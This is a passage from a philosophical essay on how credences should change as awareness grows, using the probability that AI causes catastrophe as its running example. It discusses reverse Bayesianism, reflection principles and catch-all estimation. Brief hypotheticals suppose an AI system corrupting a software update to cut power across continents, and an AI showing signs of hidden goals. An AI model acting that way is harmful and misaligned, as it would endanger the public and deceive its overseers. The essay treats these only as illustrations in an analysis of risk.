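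Whether Awareness Reflection applies depends on whether the unforeseen scenario was already part of the coarse proposition, because the principle's later credence function covers only the present algebra. If awareness grows by refinement, the later credences in the old propositions still add up properly. In the jump to 0.145 they do not, because the old algebra contained only "catastrophe in a way I can describe" and "no AI catastrophe" as exclusive options, and the later credences in these are 0.095 and 0.855, which sum to 0.95 rather than 1. No probability function over the old algebra could assign those values, so the principle does not apply to this case.

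A catch-all can also be part of an event the person has already considered. Steele and Stefánsson describe a policy-maker who knows that solar radiation management might cause severe smog. In one version of this outcome, natural systems otherwise work as before. In another, the smog comes with some further disruption that the policy-maker can't describe. They call the second version a local catch-all because it is part of the event "severe smog". Likewise, "AI causes catastrophe in a way I have not conceived" is part of C.

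Someone who asks, "Should I expect my credence in C to rise as I think of more failure modes?" must already have the idea of failure modes they have not thought of. They are no longer totally unaware, so the jump to 0.145 does not describe what will happen to them. When they think of G, they will be splitting a proposition that was already in their algebra when they asked. De Canson disagrees with Steele and Stefánsson about people to whom the question has never occurred, but on both accounts the growth is a refinement for someone who asks it.

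But the person may have reached 0.10 by adding 0.06 for pathogens to 0.04 for war, and only afterwards wondered about other ways. Wondering is then itself a small growth in awareness. If they give "some other way" a credence of 0.05 and keep the old ratios between their other credences, their credence in C rises to 0.145 before they have described any new failure mode. This doesn't violate reflection, because they weren't expecting it. They would violate reflection if they kept their credence in C at 0.10 while expecting it to average 0.145 once they had filled in the missing ways.

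A suspicion can also be too narrow. Someone might suspect that people could misuse AI in further ways but never consider that a catastrophe could happen without any misuse. If G is an accident, it falls outside their catch-all, so their awareness could still expand. They couldn't have expected that expansion either, because wondering whether there are dangers besides misuse would already have widened the catch-all.

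### What the sentence supplies

In most cases, understanding the sentence "AI causes catastrophe" is enough to grasp the wide proposition, because the sentence doesn't specify how the catastrophe happens. Suppose a person had given C a credence of 0.10, and an AI system then destroyed most of the world's food supply by a route nobody had imagined. They would not claim that C was false just because the route was missing from their list. If they had sold someone a bet on C, they would have to pay. De Canson notes that recognising an example is too easy a test to separate ordinary propositions from catch-alls. The same ease suggests that C is no more mysterious than "the book is a novel", which people understand without being able to list every novel.

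The main exception is someone who believes their list is complete. They might be convinced, for example, that AI could only do great harm through weapons that people connect to it. De Canson discusses a similar case, in which someone is sure that every book must be a novel or a collection of poems. If the space of possibilities is objective, this person is mistaken about what is possible. De Canson treats this as an instance of logical omniscience, the problem that Bayesianism requires people to recognise every necessary truth although nobody can. If the space depends on what the person takes to be possible, as in de Canson's later proposal, their algebra contains no further failure modes, and G really would come from outside it.

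Such people are probably rare. Those who dismiss unlisted failure modes usually find them improbable. Finding a possibility improbable means having a low credence in it, and any possibility to which someone assigns a credence, even 0, is in their algebra.

A more common problem is that someone understands the wide proposition but takes their number from a list. They say "AI causes catastrophe", and mean it in the ordinary open-ended sense, but 0.10 is really their credence in the pathogen or the war. One can check by asking for their credence that AI will cause no catastrophe of any kind, described or not. If they answer 0.90, then 0.10 was their credence in the wide C. If they answer 0.85, the list gets 0.10 and they have left 0.05 for other ways, so their credence in C is already 0.15. Their credence in C need not rise just because they later put names to some of those other ways. (They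 might also come to count more kinds of harm as catastrophes, but that would change C itself.)

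## Changes in the coarse probability that reflection allows

Someone with the wide C had already counted G when they gave C a credence of 0.10, so thinking of G only divides C. That still leaves open how their credence in C may move. Here are three claims that people easily run together:

- Credence in C never changes when awareness grows.
- Credence in C has no expected change, because the possible later credences average 0.10.
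- Credence in C is unlikely to rise, because the chance of a later credence above 0.10 is at most one half.

Reflection requires only that the expected change in a credence be zero, so a credence can move a lot and still satisfy it. Knowing that a rise is unlikely is not enough to tell whether reflection holds. Suppose a person whose credence that AI causes catastrophe is 0.10 sees a 10% chance of ending up at 0.60 and a 90% chance of ending up at 0.09. Their credence will probably fall slightly, but the average of their possible future credences, weighted by probability, is 0.141, so they violate reflection.

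### The case for keeping C fixed

The claim that C never changes follows from reverse Bayesianism, at least when C and "no AI catastrophe" both count as basic propositions. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) developed the rule in *Reverse Bayesianism* for a model in which each possibility specifies what every available act would lead to. With two acts and two consequences, there are four possibilities. Discovering a third consequence adds five more, for a total of nine. Their example is syphilis, which Europeans did not know as a consequence of sex until they reached the New World. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the original four possibilities in two, for a total of eight. The example here is the nuclear chain reaction of 1942, a new way to produce electricity and explosions.

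Karni and Vierø prove that people whose choices satisfy certain axioms will keep the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities, whether they discover a consequence or an act. When they discover a consequence, the probabilities of the old possibilities all fall by the same proportion, and the rest goes to the new ones. When they discover an act, a pair of possibilities replaces each old one, and the pair's total probability equals the old one's.

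The same reasoning keeps C at 0.10, because the ratio of C to "no AI catastrophe" has to stay at 1:9. The rule fixes only ratios between old credences, so it does not determine how much of the 0.10 goes to G.

One of the axioms comes close to assuming this result. It requires a person who prefers one bet to another on the old possibilities to keep that preference between the matching bets on the pairs that replace them. Anyone who thought of G and became more worried about C would change some of those preferences, so a person who finds such a change reasonable will not accept the axiom.

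Richard Bradley, quoted in Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020), gives a more direct reason. He holds that learning one could have drawn finer distinctions is no reason to revise one's opinion of the propositions one already had. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that tomorrow will be cold and cloudy, and then realises that it could also be either humid or dry. Bradley thinks they should divide the 0.2 between the humid and dry versions, since the new distinction doesn't suggest that a cold and cloudy day is any more likely than it seemed.

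### Ideas that connect what a person already knows

Steele and Stefánsson reply that some distinctions do suggest such things. In their cinema example, a person who is unsure between a thriller and a comedy thinks of easy and difficult dialogue. They know that the owner of the cinema is simple-minded, so they think the dialogue will probably be easy. They also associate easy dialogue with thrillers. Steele and Stefánsson give no figures, but suppose the person started with 0.50 for each genre and now has these credences:

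| | Thriller | Comedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dialogue | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Difficult dialogue | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | **0.62** | **0.38** | **1.00** |

The ratio of thriller to comedy has risen from 1:1 to about 1.6:1. This growth in awareness is a refinement, and reverse Bayesianism would have kept both genres at 0.50.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the person's awareness grows when they gain the idea that dialogue varies in difficulty, even if this also shows that their earlier credences were poor. One could object that the person is just correcting a mistake, since they knew about the owner all along and should have expected a thriller from the start. But although they had most of what they needed for that inference, they couldn't make it without the idea they lacked.

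New failure modes can supply links of this kind. Suppose a person believes that most electricity grids depend on software from a few suppliers, but has never connected this with AI. G is a scenario in which an AI system corrupts one supplier's update and power fails across several continents. Once the person thinks of G, the belief about suppliers supports C, and the person may reasonably raise their probability for C above 0.10.

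A new idea can also lower a credence. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, someone sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house. They conclude the two are having an affair, but then another friend suggests the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party. Similarly, a person who took an AI system's odd behaviour as a sign of hidden goals might think of an innocent explanation and lower their credence in C.

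### Two cases with the same structure and different answers

Mahtani's counterexamples are closer to the puzzle about C, because in each a person knows one way for a coarse proposition to be true and then thinks of another.

In one example, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob, so your credence that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that the flat might have a second tenant.

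Under reverse Bayesianism, the credence that the other tenant is singing must be 0, because "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" had equal credences and so must stay equal. The same result follows if the rule applies only to propositions that exclude each other. The credences that the landlord is singing and that a tenant is singing must then stay at 0.5 each, and the credence that Bob is singing must stay equal to the landlord's, which again leaves 0 for the other tenant. It seems more reasonable to take some credence from both the landlord and Bob, which makes it more likely than before that a tenant is singing.

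In Mahtani's other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Your credence in tails should stay at 0.5, so any credence you give to Stonehenge should come entirely from your credence in the lion. The table's figures of 0.2 for the other tenant and 0.1 for Stonehenge are illustrative.

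| | Shower, before | Shower, after | Coin, before | Coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative (landlord, heads) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Known way (Bob, lion) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| New way (other tenant, Stonehenge) | none | 0.2 | none | 0.1 |
| **Coarse proposition (a tenant, tails)** | **0.5** | **0.6** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The two "before" columns are identical, so no rule that depends only on the old credences and the logical relations between the propositions can give both answers. Steele and Stefánsson had proposed keeping the ratio of the credences in two old propositions only when the new proposition favours neither of them. That works for the shower, where it keeps the landlord and Bob equally likely. But it also keeps heads as likely as the lion, so any credence in Stonehenge would make a fair coin more likely to land tails.

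The coin is also a counterexample to a weaker rule that Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. This rule requires old credences to stay the same, supposing that one of the old possibilities is true. The credence in a lion was 0.5. Supposing that the coin shows either heads or a lion, it is now 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Steele and Stefánsson accept the counterexample and now offer their restricted version of reverse Bayesianism only as a description of when ratios happen to stay the same.

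*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* traces the difference to attitudes people have towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. On a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, you would hardly be surprised to discover that another tenant was in the shower, but you would be astonished to discover this in the small flat of two close friends who tell you everything. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, so your conscious credences cannot explain the difference. Mahtani concludes that you had some attitude towards that possibility all along, perhaps even a credence, and that it helps to determine how your credences should change once the possibility comes to mind.

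A credence of 0.10 in C could resemble either example. The person may have based it on a general consideration, such as how often powerful new technologies have led to disaster. That consideration corresponds to the coin's fairness, and G's probability is just part of the 0.10. Or they may have weighed the failure modes they knew against the prospect that all goes well, much as you weighed Bob against the landlord. In that case, some of G's probability should come from the 0.90 too. The reflection principle doesn't determine which of these describes the person, but if they can already see that it is the second, they have a reason to raise their credence above 0.10 before anyone describes G.

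### What the arguments for updating support

If the counterexamples are right, the general arguments for updating by conditionalization should not require C to stay fixed. Pettigrew examines six of these arguments and asks what each would require when a person's awareness grows instead of their evidence. The arguments form three pairs, each with a practical argument about the results of one's choices and an epistemic argument about the accuracy of one's credences.

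Peter Brown's practical argument, like the epistemic one by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, compares plans for responding to evidence by their expected results. Calculating those results requires knowing which evidence would turn up in each possible world. But the worlds a person can now describe do not settle how their awareness will grow, so the person cannot compare plans for responding to that growth. On Pettigrew's reading, these arguments leave a person free to adopt any new credences when their awareness grows.

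David Lewis's betting argument and its epistemic counterpart give a modest requirement, which Pettigrew calls the Weak Reflection Principle. It says that a person's present credences must be some weighted average of the credences they might adopt later. Huttegger's result about richer algebras has the same condition and the same weakness, which is that the weights need not be the person's own probabilities. The principle barely restricts an actual change in credence. If someone has moved from 0.10 to 0.12, one can always imagine that they would have moved to 0.02 had they thought of something else, and 0.10 is a weighted average of 0.12 and 0.02.

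Only Gallow's argument and its practical counterpart support a fixed C. Both use the old credences to judge which new ones would be best. In a refinement, keeping the old credences always comes out best by this test, so C would stay at 0.10. Pettigrew calls this requirement Conservatism and thinks it too strict. For example, you might give a credence of 1/3 each to your friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, because you know nothing that favours any of these. If you then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, you might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, which raises your credence that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2.

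Pettigrew's explanation is that you realise you would have chosen different credences if you had known about the four positions at the start, so it no longer matters which credences your old ones recommend. Most of your other credences are unaffected. For example, learning about ordoliberals gives you no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

Equal division, as in this example, would be a poor way to arrive at a credence in C, because anyone can lengthen a list of failure modes by describing them more finely. Equal shares for a pathogen, a war and no AI catastrophe would put C at 2/3, and adding G would raise it to 3/4, however far-fetched G was. But it is still worth asking, as in the example, whether the person would have said 0.10 if they had known about G from the beginning. If they would have said 0.12, it is hard to see why they should stay at 0.10 just because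 they thought of G later.

### Evidence that arrives with the scenario

Many apparent effects of greater awareness are due to evidence that came with it. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) proposes a rule, extended Bayesianism, that separates the two. The person first extends their credences to the new, finer propositions without changing their credences in the old ones, then conditionalizes on what they have learned. They may do both at once, in which case the intermediate credences are only a way to check the result.

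In Piermont's example, a patient waiting for test results knows of three diseases that could explain their symptoms, D, E and F, and has credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in them. The doctor calls to say that F has two variants, F1 and F2, and that the tests rule out F2. The patient could not have planned for this, because they had no credence in F2.

| | Before the call | After dividing F | After ruling out F2 |
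|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| E | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| F1 | none | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| F2 | none | 1/8 | 0 |
| **F in total** | **1/4** | **1/4** | **1/7** |

Hearing that F has two variants leaves F at 1/4, and the news about F2 lowers it to 1/7. D stays twice as likely as E because the evidence does not count against either. The figure of 1/7 assumes an even split between F1 and F2. Piermont's rule does not specify how to divide an old credence, so two patients could follow it and end up with different credences in F.

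Now suppose that a person reads a paper that describes G and also reports a test in which an AI system took the first step towards it. They divide their 0.10 into 0.02 for catastrophe through G and 0.08 for AI catastrophe in any other way. They think the test had a 50% chance of this result if G is going to happen and a 10% chance otherwise. The result then had a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.108. Their new credence in C is:

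(0.02 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.1) / 0.108 ≈ 0.167

The whole rise comes from the test. If the system had not taken that step, the person's credence in C would have fallen to about 0.092. Once the person has divided C, the credences after the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.10, as reflection requires. Someone who remembers only that "reading about G took me from 0.10 to 0.17" might conclude that learning of a new failure mode in itself raises the probability of C, because they overlook the other result the test could have had.

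How the scenario reached them also matters. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), which applies reverse Bayesianism to contracts, discusses the worry that one party may have a strategic reason for making another aware of something. A campaigner who wants stricter rules and a company that wants looser ones will mention different failure modes. A speaker's choice to mention G or leave it out is therefore evidence too, and a listener can take it into account separately from G itself.

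Piermont's rule allows very large changes when the evidence is compatible with every old proposition but guaranteed by none. The patient's evidence ruled out no part of D or E, which limits how the credences in them can change. The result of the safety test, by contrast, is compatible with both C and "no AI catastrophe", and neither guarantees it. The rule therefore allows the credence in C to take almost any value, depending on how the person fills in the finer credences. Piermont compares this to a paradigm shift.

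Steele and Stefánsson would not accept that Piermont's two steps describe every case. In the cinema example, the person learns nothing after it occurs to them that dialogue can be difficult. A defender of fixed ratios could insist that a separate learning event must follow, but Steele and Stefánsson find such an event unmotivated and hard to explain. Mahtani notes that people often change their minds without new evidence, as when a philosopher who has long considered three propositions suddenly sees how they are connected. An ideal standard that made all such changes irrational would be a strange one to apply to C, since nobody has worked out everything that follows from what they already know about AI.

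### A change that is certain but has no direction

A person can even be sure that their credences will break reverse Bayesianism and still obey reflection. Steele and Stefánsson show this with the person who is deciding whether to go to the beach. Suppose this person thinks that greater awareness will leave them in one of two states, and that these are equally likely:

| | Now | Possible later state 1 | Possible later state 2 | Average of the later states |
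|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cloudy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Something else | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The person now thinks sunny and cloudy equally likely, but is certain that they will come to think one of them three times as likely as the other. Reverse Bayesianism forbids planning for such a change. Awareness Reflection permits it, because the person's possible future credences in each proposition average out to their present credence in it. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that Awareness Reflection is the weaker requirement. Anyone who expects to keep all their old credences satisfies it, and so do many people who expect to change them.

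The difference can affect what a person does today. Someone deciding whether to go to the beach will treat sunny and cloudy weather as equally likely if they care only about averages. But if they dislike being unsure of their later opinion, they may stay at home to avoid arriving just as clouds come to seem three times as likely as sun.

So a person whose credence in C is 0.10 can be certain that this credence will change, for instance to 0.04 or 0.16 with equal chances.

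### A rise that is likely but not expected

The possible changes also need not be equally likely. Suppose the person thinks there is an 80% chance that their credence in C will be 0.12 next year and a 20% chance that it will be 0.02. The average is:

0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.096 + 0.004 = 0.10

They will probably become more worried, but they have no reason to raise their credence today, because the possible fall of 0.08 is four times as large as the possible rise of 0.02 and a quarter as likely. In general, reflection requires the chance of a rise multiplied by its average size to equal the chance of a fall multiplied by its average size.

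Someone who raised their credence after eight of the last ten new failure modes and lowered it after the other two should not necessarily expect a rise on average, because that also depends on the size of the changes. If the rises averaged 0.01 and the falls averaged 0.04, the changes cancel out, and the record suggests an expected change of zero. If the falls also averaged 0.01, the record suggests an expected rise, and the person should raise their credence now.

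For a likely rise to be acceptable, something has to be able to cause the larger fall. The person might discover that many failure modes depend on the same step and that this step is easy to block. Or they might search hard for new failure modes and find none. A person who was fairly confident of finding some, and who would have become more worried if they had, should then become less worried. (That would be ordinary evidence about how their search went, so it falls under the standard reflection principle instead of Awareness Reflection.)

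Carlsmith's 2023 essay gives an example with larger numbers, about GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical future model. A person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They put the probability of AI doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their present estimate should be 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42. The estimate then has an 80% chance of rising by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of falling by 32.

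Carlsmith contrasts this with a person who gives the same 80% chance that GPT-6 will be scary smart but has not really imagined meeting such a model. They put doom at 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and at 10% if it is not, so their overall estimate is 18%. If they would jump to 50% on seeing a scary smart model, the average of their later estimates is 42%. Both people will probably become more worried, so the likely direction of change does not distinguish them. The difference is that only the second person's current estimate is below the average of their later ones.

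When a person's estimate of a risk is likely to rise, it is usually because the risk depends on something probable that has not happened yet. They first see that thing happen, which raises their estimate, and only later find out whether they are safe. Carlsmith thinks this may describe some reasonable views about AI, but warns that in most situations people should expect to move towards the truth. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should then usually expect to become less worried over time, and should suspect a mistake if they keep becoming more worried.

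A likely rise is weak evidence for C. In the example with 0.12 and 0.02, there is a 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.704 chance that the person's probability rises to 0.12 and AI causes no catastrophe. Dividing by 0.90, the chance of no AI catastrophe, gives about a 78% chance that the person's probability will rise next year even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

### How large a likely rise can be

Reflection also limits how likely a large rise can be. Let p be today's credence in C, and let q be the chance that the later credence will be at least k times as high, where k is greater than 1. The outcomes that reach kp contribute at least q × kp to the average. The other outcomes cannot contribute less than 0, because no credence is negative. The average must equal p, so:

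p ≥ q × k × p

Dividing both sides by kp gives q ≤ 1/k, which is Markov's inequality. A person whose probability for C is now 0.10 can therefore assign at most a 1/2 chance to having a probability of 0.20 or higher next year, at most 1/5 to having 0.50 or higher, and at most 1/10 to becoming certain of C.

The limit also applies to the chance of ever reaching a given level, provided the person expects to obey reflection at every step. For 0.20, the same calculation applies if the "later time" is the first day on which their credence reaches 0.20, or the last day of the period if it never does. Carlsmith states this stronger form of the limit, saying that a person at 1% should think it no more than 50% likely that they will ever be at 2%.

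People can rarely use the full allowance, because it assumes that every other outcome takes the credence to 0. Suppose the person is sure that their credence in C will never fall below some floor f. The other outcomes then contribute at least (1 − q) × f, and the limit becomes:

q ≤ (p − f) / (kp − f)

A person who thinks nothing could make them much less worried must also think they are unlikely to become much more worried. If their probability is 0.10 and they cannot imagine it falling below 0.05, the chance of it reaching 0.20 is at most 0.05/0.15, or 1/3. If they cannot imagine it falling below 0.08, the chance is at most 0.02/0.12, or 1/6. The example with an 80% chance of 0.12 is exactly at the limit, because its lowest value is 0.02 and 0.08/0.10 = 0.8.

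The limit is hardest to respect for very small credences, because a change that looks tiny can multiply them many times over. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate that the probability of AI doom was 0.00002%, or one in five million. (Thorstad later called this too generous and doubted that such estimates make sense.) Anyone with that credence can assign at most a 1 in 10,000 chance to ever reaching 0.2%. If they also think the next generation of models will more likely than not impress them, and would raise their credence to 1% if it did, their credences are inconsistent. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% has a 0.01% credence in survival, so they can assign at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

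Small rises add up as well. Suppose a person's credence has an 80% chance of growing by a fifth each year and a 20% chance of falling to a fifth of its size, so the expected change each year is zero. Ten rises in a row would take the credence from 0.10 to about 0.62. Reflection caps the chance of reaching that level at about 16%, and if the years are independent, the chance of ten straight rises is only about 11%. A rise is therefore likely in any one year, but ten in a row are unlikely.

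### Everyday predictions of growing worry

Many ordinary remarks about worrying more in future are compatible with reflection, though some require the speaker to accept something else. These are for a person who now has a credence of 0.10 in C:

| Prediction | Does reflection allow it? |
|---|---|
| "I will know of more ways for AI to cause catastrophe." | Yes. A longer list need not change the total. |
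| "My number will probably be higher next year." | Yes, if a less likely but larger fall is possible. |
| "Any new failure mode I come across will raise my number." | Only if they might come across none, and would then lower it. |
| "There is a one in three chance that I will reach 0.20." | Yes, if their credence averages 0.05 in the other cases. |
| "I will probably reach 0.20." | No. The chance is at most one half. |
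| "My number might go up, but it will never go down." | No. With no possible fall, the average is above 0.10. |

The prediction about new failure modes is close to what the person in the original puzzle believes. Suppose their current credence is 0.10, and they see a 70% chance of coming across a new failure mode next year, which they think would raise their credence to 0.12. Reflection then requires their credence to average about 0.053 in the remaining 30% of cases. If they would in fact stay at 0.10 after a year without new ideas, their expected later credence is 0.114, so their current credence should already be 0.114.

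Reflection relates a person's credences only to that same person's later ones, so someone with a credence of 0.10 in "AI causes catastrophe" can keep it while expecting public concern about AI to grow for decades. They would have a reason to change it if they expected the public to learn something that they themselves did not yet know.

Worry is also a feeling, and it can grow while a credence stays the same. Carlsmith describes accepting the argument for AI risk for years before it felt real, and compares this to young men who go to war knowing in the abstract that some of their friends will die. A person who says "I will be more frightened when I see it" may be predicting only a stronger feeling. But if they would also assign a higher probability when frightened, and think the higher probability would be better, then on average they expect their probability to rise, unless something else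 could lower it enough to offset this.

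## Conscious unawareness with a probability for the catch-all

Conscious unawareness is knowing or suspecting that there are relevant possibilities one has not conceived. The person whose credence in C is 0.10 allows for such possibilities by adding 0.03 for a catch-all to the 0.07 they assign to failure modes they can name.

### Moving credence from the catch-all to the list

Suppose the person thinks of G and gives a credence of 0.02 to catastrophe through G and none of the older ways. If they take all of it from the catch-all, C stays where it was:

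| | Before G | After G |
|---|---|---|
| Named failure modes | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Catch-all | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| **C** | **0.10** | **0.10** |
| No AI catastrophe | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The person could have predicted that the total for named failure modes would rise, because anything they thought of would add to it. This is consistent with reflection, since "a failure mode I can name" covers a different set of failure modes each time the list grows. Suppose they wrote down their list in January. Their credence in "AI catastrophe through a failure mode on the January list" was 0.07 and did not change when they thought of G. The 0.09 is their credence in "AI catastrophe through a failure mode on the January list or through G", which was not in their algebra in January.

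The catch-all, "AI catastrophe in a way missing from the January list", also keeps its probability of 0.03. G now accounts for 0.02 of that, and the remaining 0.01 is for ways that are still missing. Someone can therefore expect the list to get longer without expecting AI catastrophe to become more probable.

Someone who has no catch-all and sets their credence in C by adding up the list starts at 0.07 and moves to 0.09 when they think of G. If the allowance of 0.03 was about right, further discoveries will take them towards 0.10. At each step AI seems to them more dangerous than they had thought, but they could have predicted the rise.

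Reflection also sets a minimum credence for the catch-all. The person's later credence in "a way missing from the January list" will be their total credence in the entries added since, plus their credence in ways still missing, which cannot be negative. So if they expect their total credence in the new entries to be 0.05 in five years, their credence in the catch-all must be at least 0.05 now. If it is 0.03, they can expect new entries to add at most 0.03, however long they keep looking.

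### Evidence from past surprises

Some people would refuse to give the catch-all a probability. Someone who gives it 0.03 needs a reason for not choosing 0.003 or 0.3.

We can at least measure a person's credence in the catch-all. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) describes a method that offers bets on whether something unforeseen will turn up. For C, one ticket would pay if AI causes catastrophe in a way missing from the January list, which anyone could check, and another would pay with a known chance, as in a lottery. If the person finds the two equally attractive when the lottery's chance is 3%, their credence in the catch-all is 0.03. This method doesn't show that the credence is reasonable.

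Past surprises are evidence that there are possibilities one has not thought of. Grant and Quiggin (2013) show in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* that, on the standard logical interpretations of belief and awareness, a player in a game cannot believe that there are propositions they are unaware of. They argue that someone of limited rationality can still have inductive support for this belief, because they remember becoming aware of new things and can see that other people are unaware of things they themselves know. Someone with a list of failure modes can reason in both ways, by checking what their own earlier lists left out and what other people's lists leave out.

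The person can also use an old list to estimate the catch-all's probability. Suppose the failure modes on their list from five years ago now have a total credence of 0.05, and the ones they have added since have 0.02. The old list was then missing 2/7 of the present list's total credence of 0.07. If the present list is missing the same share of C, then 0.07 is 5/7 of the credence in C, which puts C at 0.098 and the catch-all at 0.028.

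This estimate counts only the gaps that the person has since filled, so it could be too low if some ways for AI to cause catastrophe have escaped notice throughout. It could also be too high if people tend to think of the most probable failure modes first, because the ones still missing would then be less probable than those added in the last five years.

Showing that something is missing is also easier than showing that it matters. A hundred missing failure modes might have a combined probability of one in ten thousand. Surprises are also not always harmful. Steele and Stefánsson point out that most people in the 1960s, when computers the size of small houses could exchange information, did not foresee that people would carry computers in their pockets. This example supports expecting surprises from a new technology, but the probability of a catch-all within C needs to be based on a record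 of harmful surprises.

Grant and Quiggin do not try to turn such records into precise forecasts. According to Karni and Vierø, people in a later model by Grant and Quiggin cannot quantify how likely surprises are. Steele and Stefánsson are more optimistic and think people can judge a catch-all's probability from what they already know, however sketchy that is.

### Methods for unseen species

Statisticians have studied a similar problem. A naturalist who has caught many butterflies wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet seen. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, discusses several rules for estimating this chance and shows which choices would reveal that a person follows them. The oldest is probably Augustus De Morgan's, from 1838, which gives 1/(T + 1) after T observations. A more flexible rule, due to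 Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell, gives:

(αk + θ) / (T + θ)

Here k is the number of species seen so far. A higher θ means the person expected more novelty at the start, and a higher α means past novelty raises their expectation of further novelty more. A third rule, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance of a new species as the share of observations that belong to species seen exactly once.

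Suppose a person has records of 20 accidents involving AI systems and sorts them into 10 kinds, 6 of which have occurred only once. Let s be the chance that the next accident will be of a new kind. If an AI catastrophe has the same chance of being of a new kind, the 0.07 for named failure modes is a fraction 1 − s of the total probability of an AI catastrophe. The catch-all then has probability 0.07 × s/(1 − s).

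| Rule | Chance of a new kind, s | Catch-all | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and Turing | 6/20 = 0.300 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| Pitman and Zabell, with α = 0.5 and θ = 1 | 6/21 = 0.286 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| De Morgan | 1/21 = 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.074 |

The largest catch-all is more than eight times the smallest, although all three come from the same record. De Morgan's rule gives such a low figure because it uses only the number of accidents, not the number of kinds. Karni and Vierø cite a version that also counts the known kinds, and it gives an even lower chance of 1/31. The figure also depends on how the person sorts the accidents. If they described each accident in enough detail to make it its own kind, Good and Turing's rule would put the chance of a new kind at 1.

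The rules of De Morgan and of Pitman and Zabell assume that the observations come from similar circumstances, in the sense that their order makes no difference. A new kind followed by a familiar one is as likely as the reverse. Inventors can fairly object that their own discovery was unique, and some discoveries change the world so much that earlier records no longer apply. Schipper answers that the assumption can still suit an agency that funds many laboratories and treats them alike. The assumption is harder to defend for AI accidents if the systems become more capable each year.

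The economist Ulrich Witt also criticizes Zabell's approach, arguing that it covers only the mildest kind of novelty, where people already know what all the possible outcomes would mean. Schipper replies that the approach does not list the outcomes in advance. It is a theory of when novelty occurs, not of what the new things are like. This answers Witt adequately but leaves a gap in the case of C, where the person needs to know how often a new kind of accident would be catastrophic, and twenty minor accidents provide little evidence about that.

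The rules Schipper discusses also require a person to believe from the start that there will always be something new to discover, which is a strong assumption about failure modes. At best, then, these methods give a rough probability for the catch-all. That is still better than just adding up the probabilities on a list, which treats the catch-all's probability as zero.

### Whether a discovery leaves more or less to discover

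If we take G's 0.02 from the catch-all, we assume that each discovery leaves less to find. Karni and Vierø's model allows other responses to a discovery. In their earlier work on reverse Bayesianism, people never expect to discover anything. This model extends that work by adding a consequence called "none of the above".

In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines. Each may succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody has thought of, so there are nine combinations of outcomes, and only four can be fully described. One medicine has been in use for years without surprises. The other is new and did better in trials. The patient might bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed and still take the old one. This pattern suggests that the patient gives some probability to effects they cannot describe, and thinks them more likely with the new medicine. The model also includes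 a utility for the unknown, which is low for people who fear it and high for people who are excited by it.

When the person discovers a new consequence, the ratios between the probabilities of the fully describable possibilities stay the same. So do the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities that involve something unknown, each of which now divides into finer ones. But the total probability of further unknowns, which Karni and Vierø call the sense of ignorance, can shrink, stay the same or grow. For example, it shrank as explorers mapped the Earth, because each discovery left fewer regions to explore, but grew with the discovery of the structure of DNA, which answered some questions and raised many more.

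The model concerns the consequences of people's actions, but the same arithmetic applies to a person who thinks of G. In each case below, G gets probability 0.02, and the ratio of the probability of the older named failure modes to that of no AI catastrophe stays at 7:90.

| | Before G | Ignorance shrinks | Ignorance stays the same | Ignorance grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older named failure modes | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
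| G | none | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Catch-all | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| No AI catastrophe | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.870 |
| **C** | **0.100** | **0.100** | **0.119** | **0.130** |

The probability of C stays at 0.10 only if the catch-all loses exactly as much probability as G gains. If the catch-all fell from 0.03 to 0.02, the person would feel less ignorant, but the probability of C would still rise to about 0.11.

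The right response depends on what G is like. If G is one more way to misuse a tool whose dangers people have studied for years, discovering it probably leaves fewer scenarios to find. But G may instead be the first scenario the person has met in which several AI systems that would each be safe alone cause a disaster together. The person may then realise that they had only considered systems one at a time, and that there could be many more scenarios of this kind.

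### What the growing case requires today

Reflection does not forbid the response in which ignorance grows, but it restricts how a person can expect it. Suppose they think there is a 0.5 chance of a discovery next year and that it would take C to 0.13. If y is their credence in C after a year without a discovery, then:

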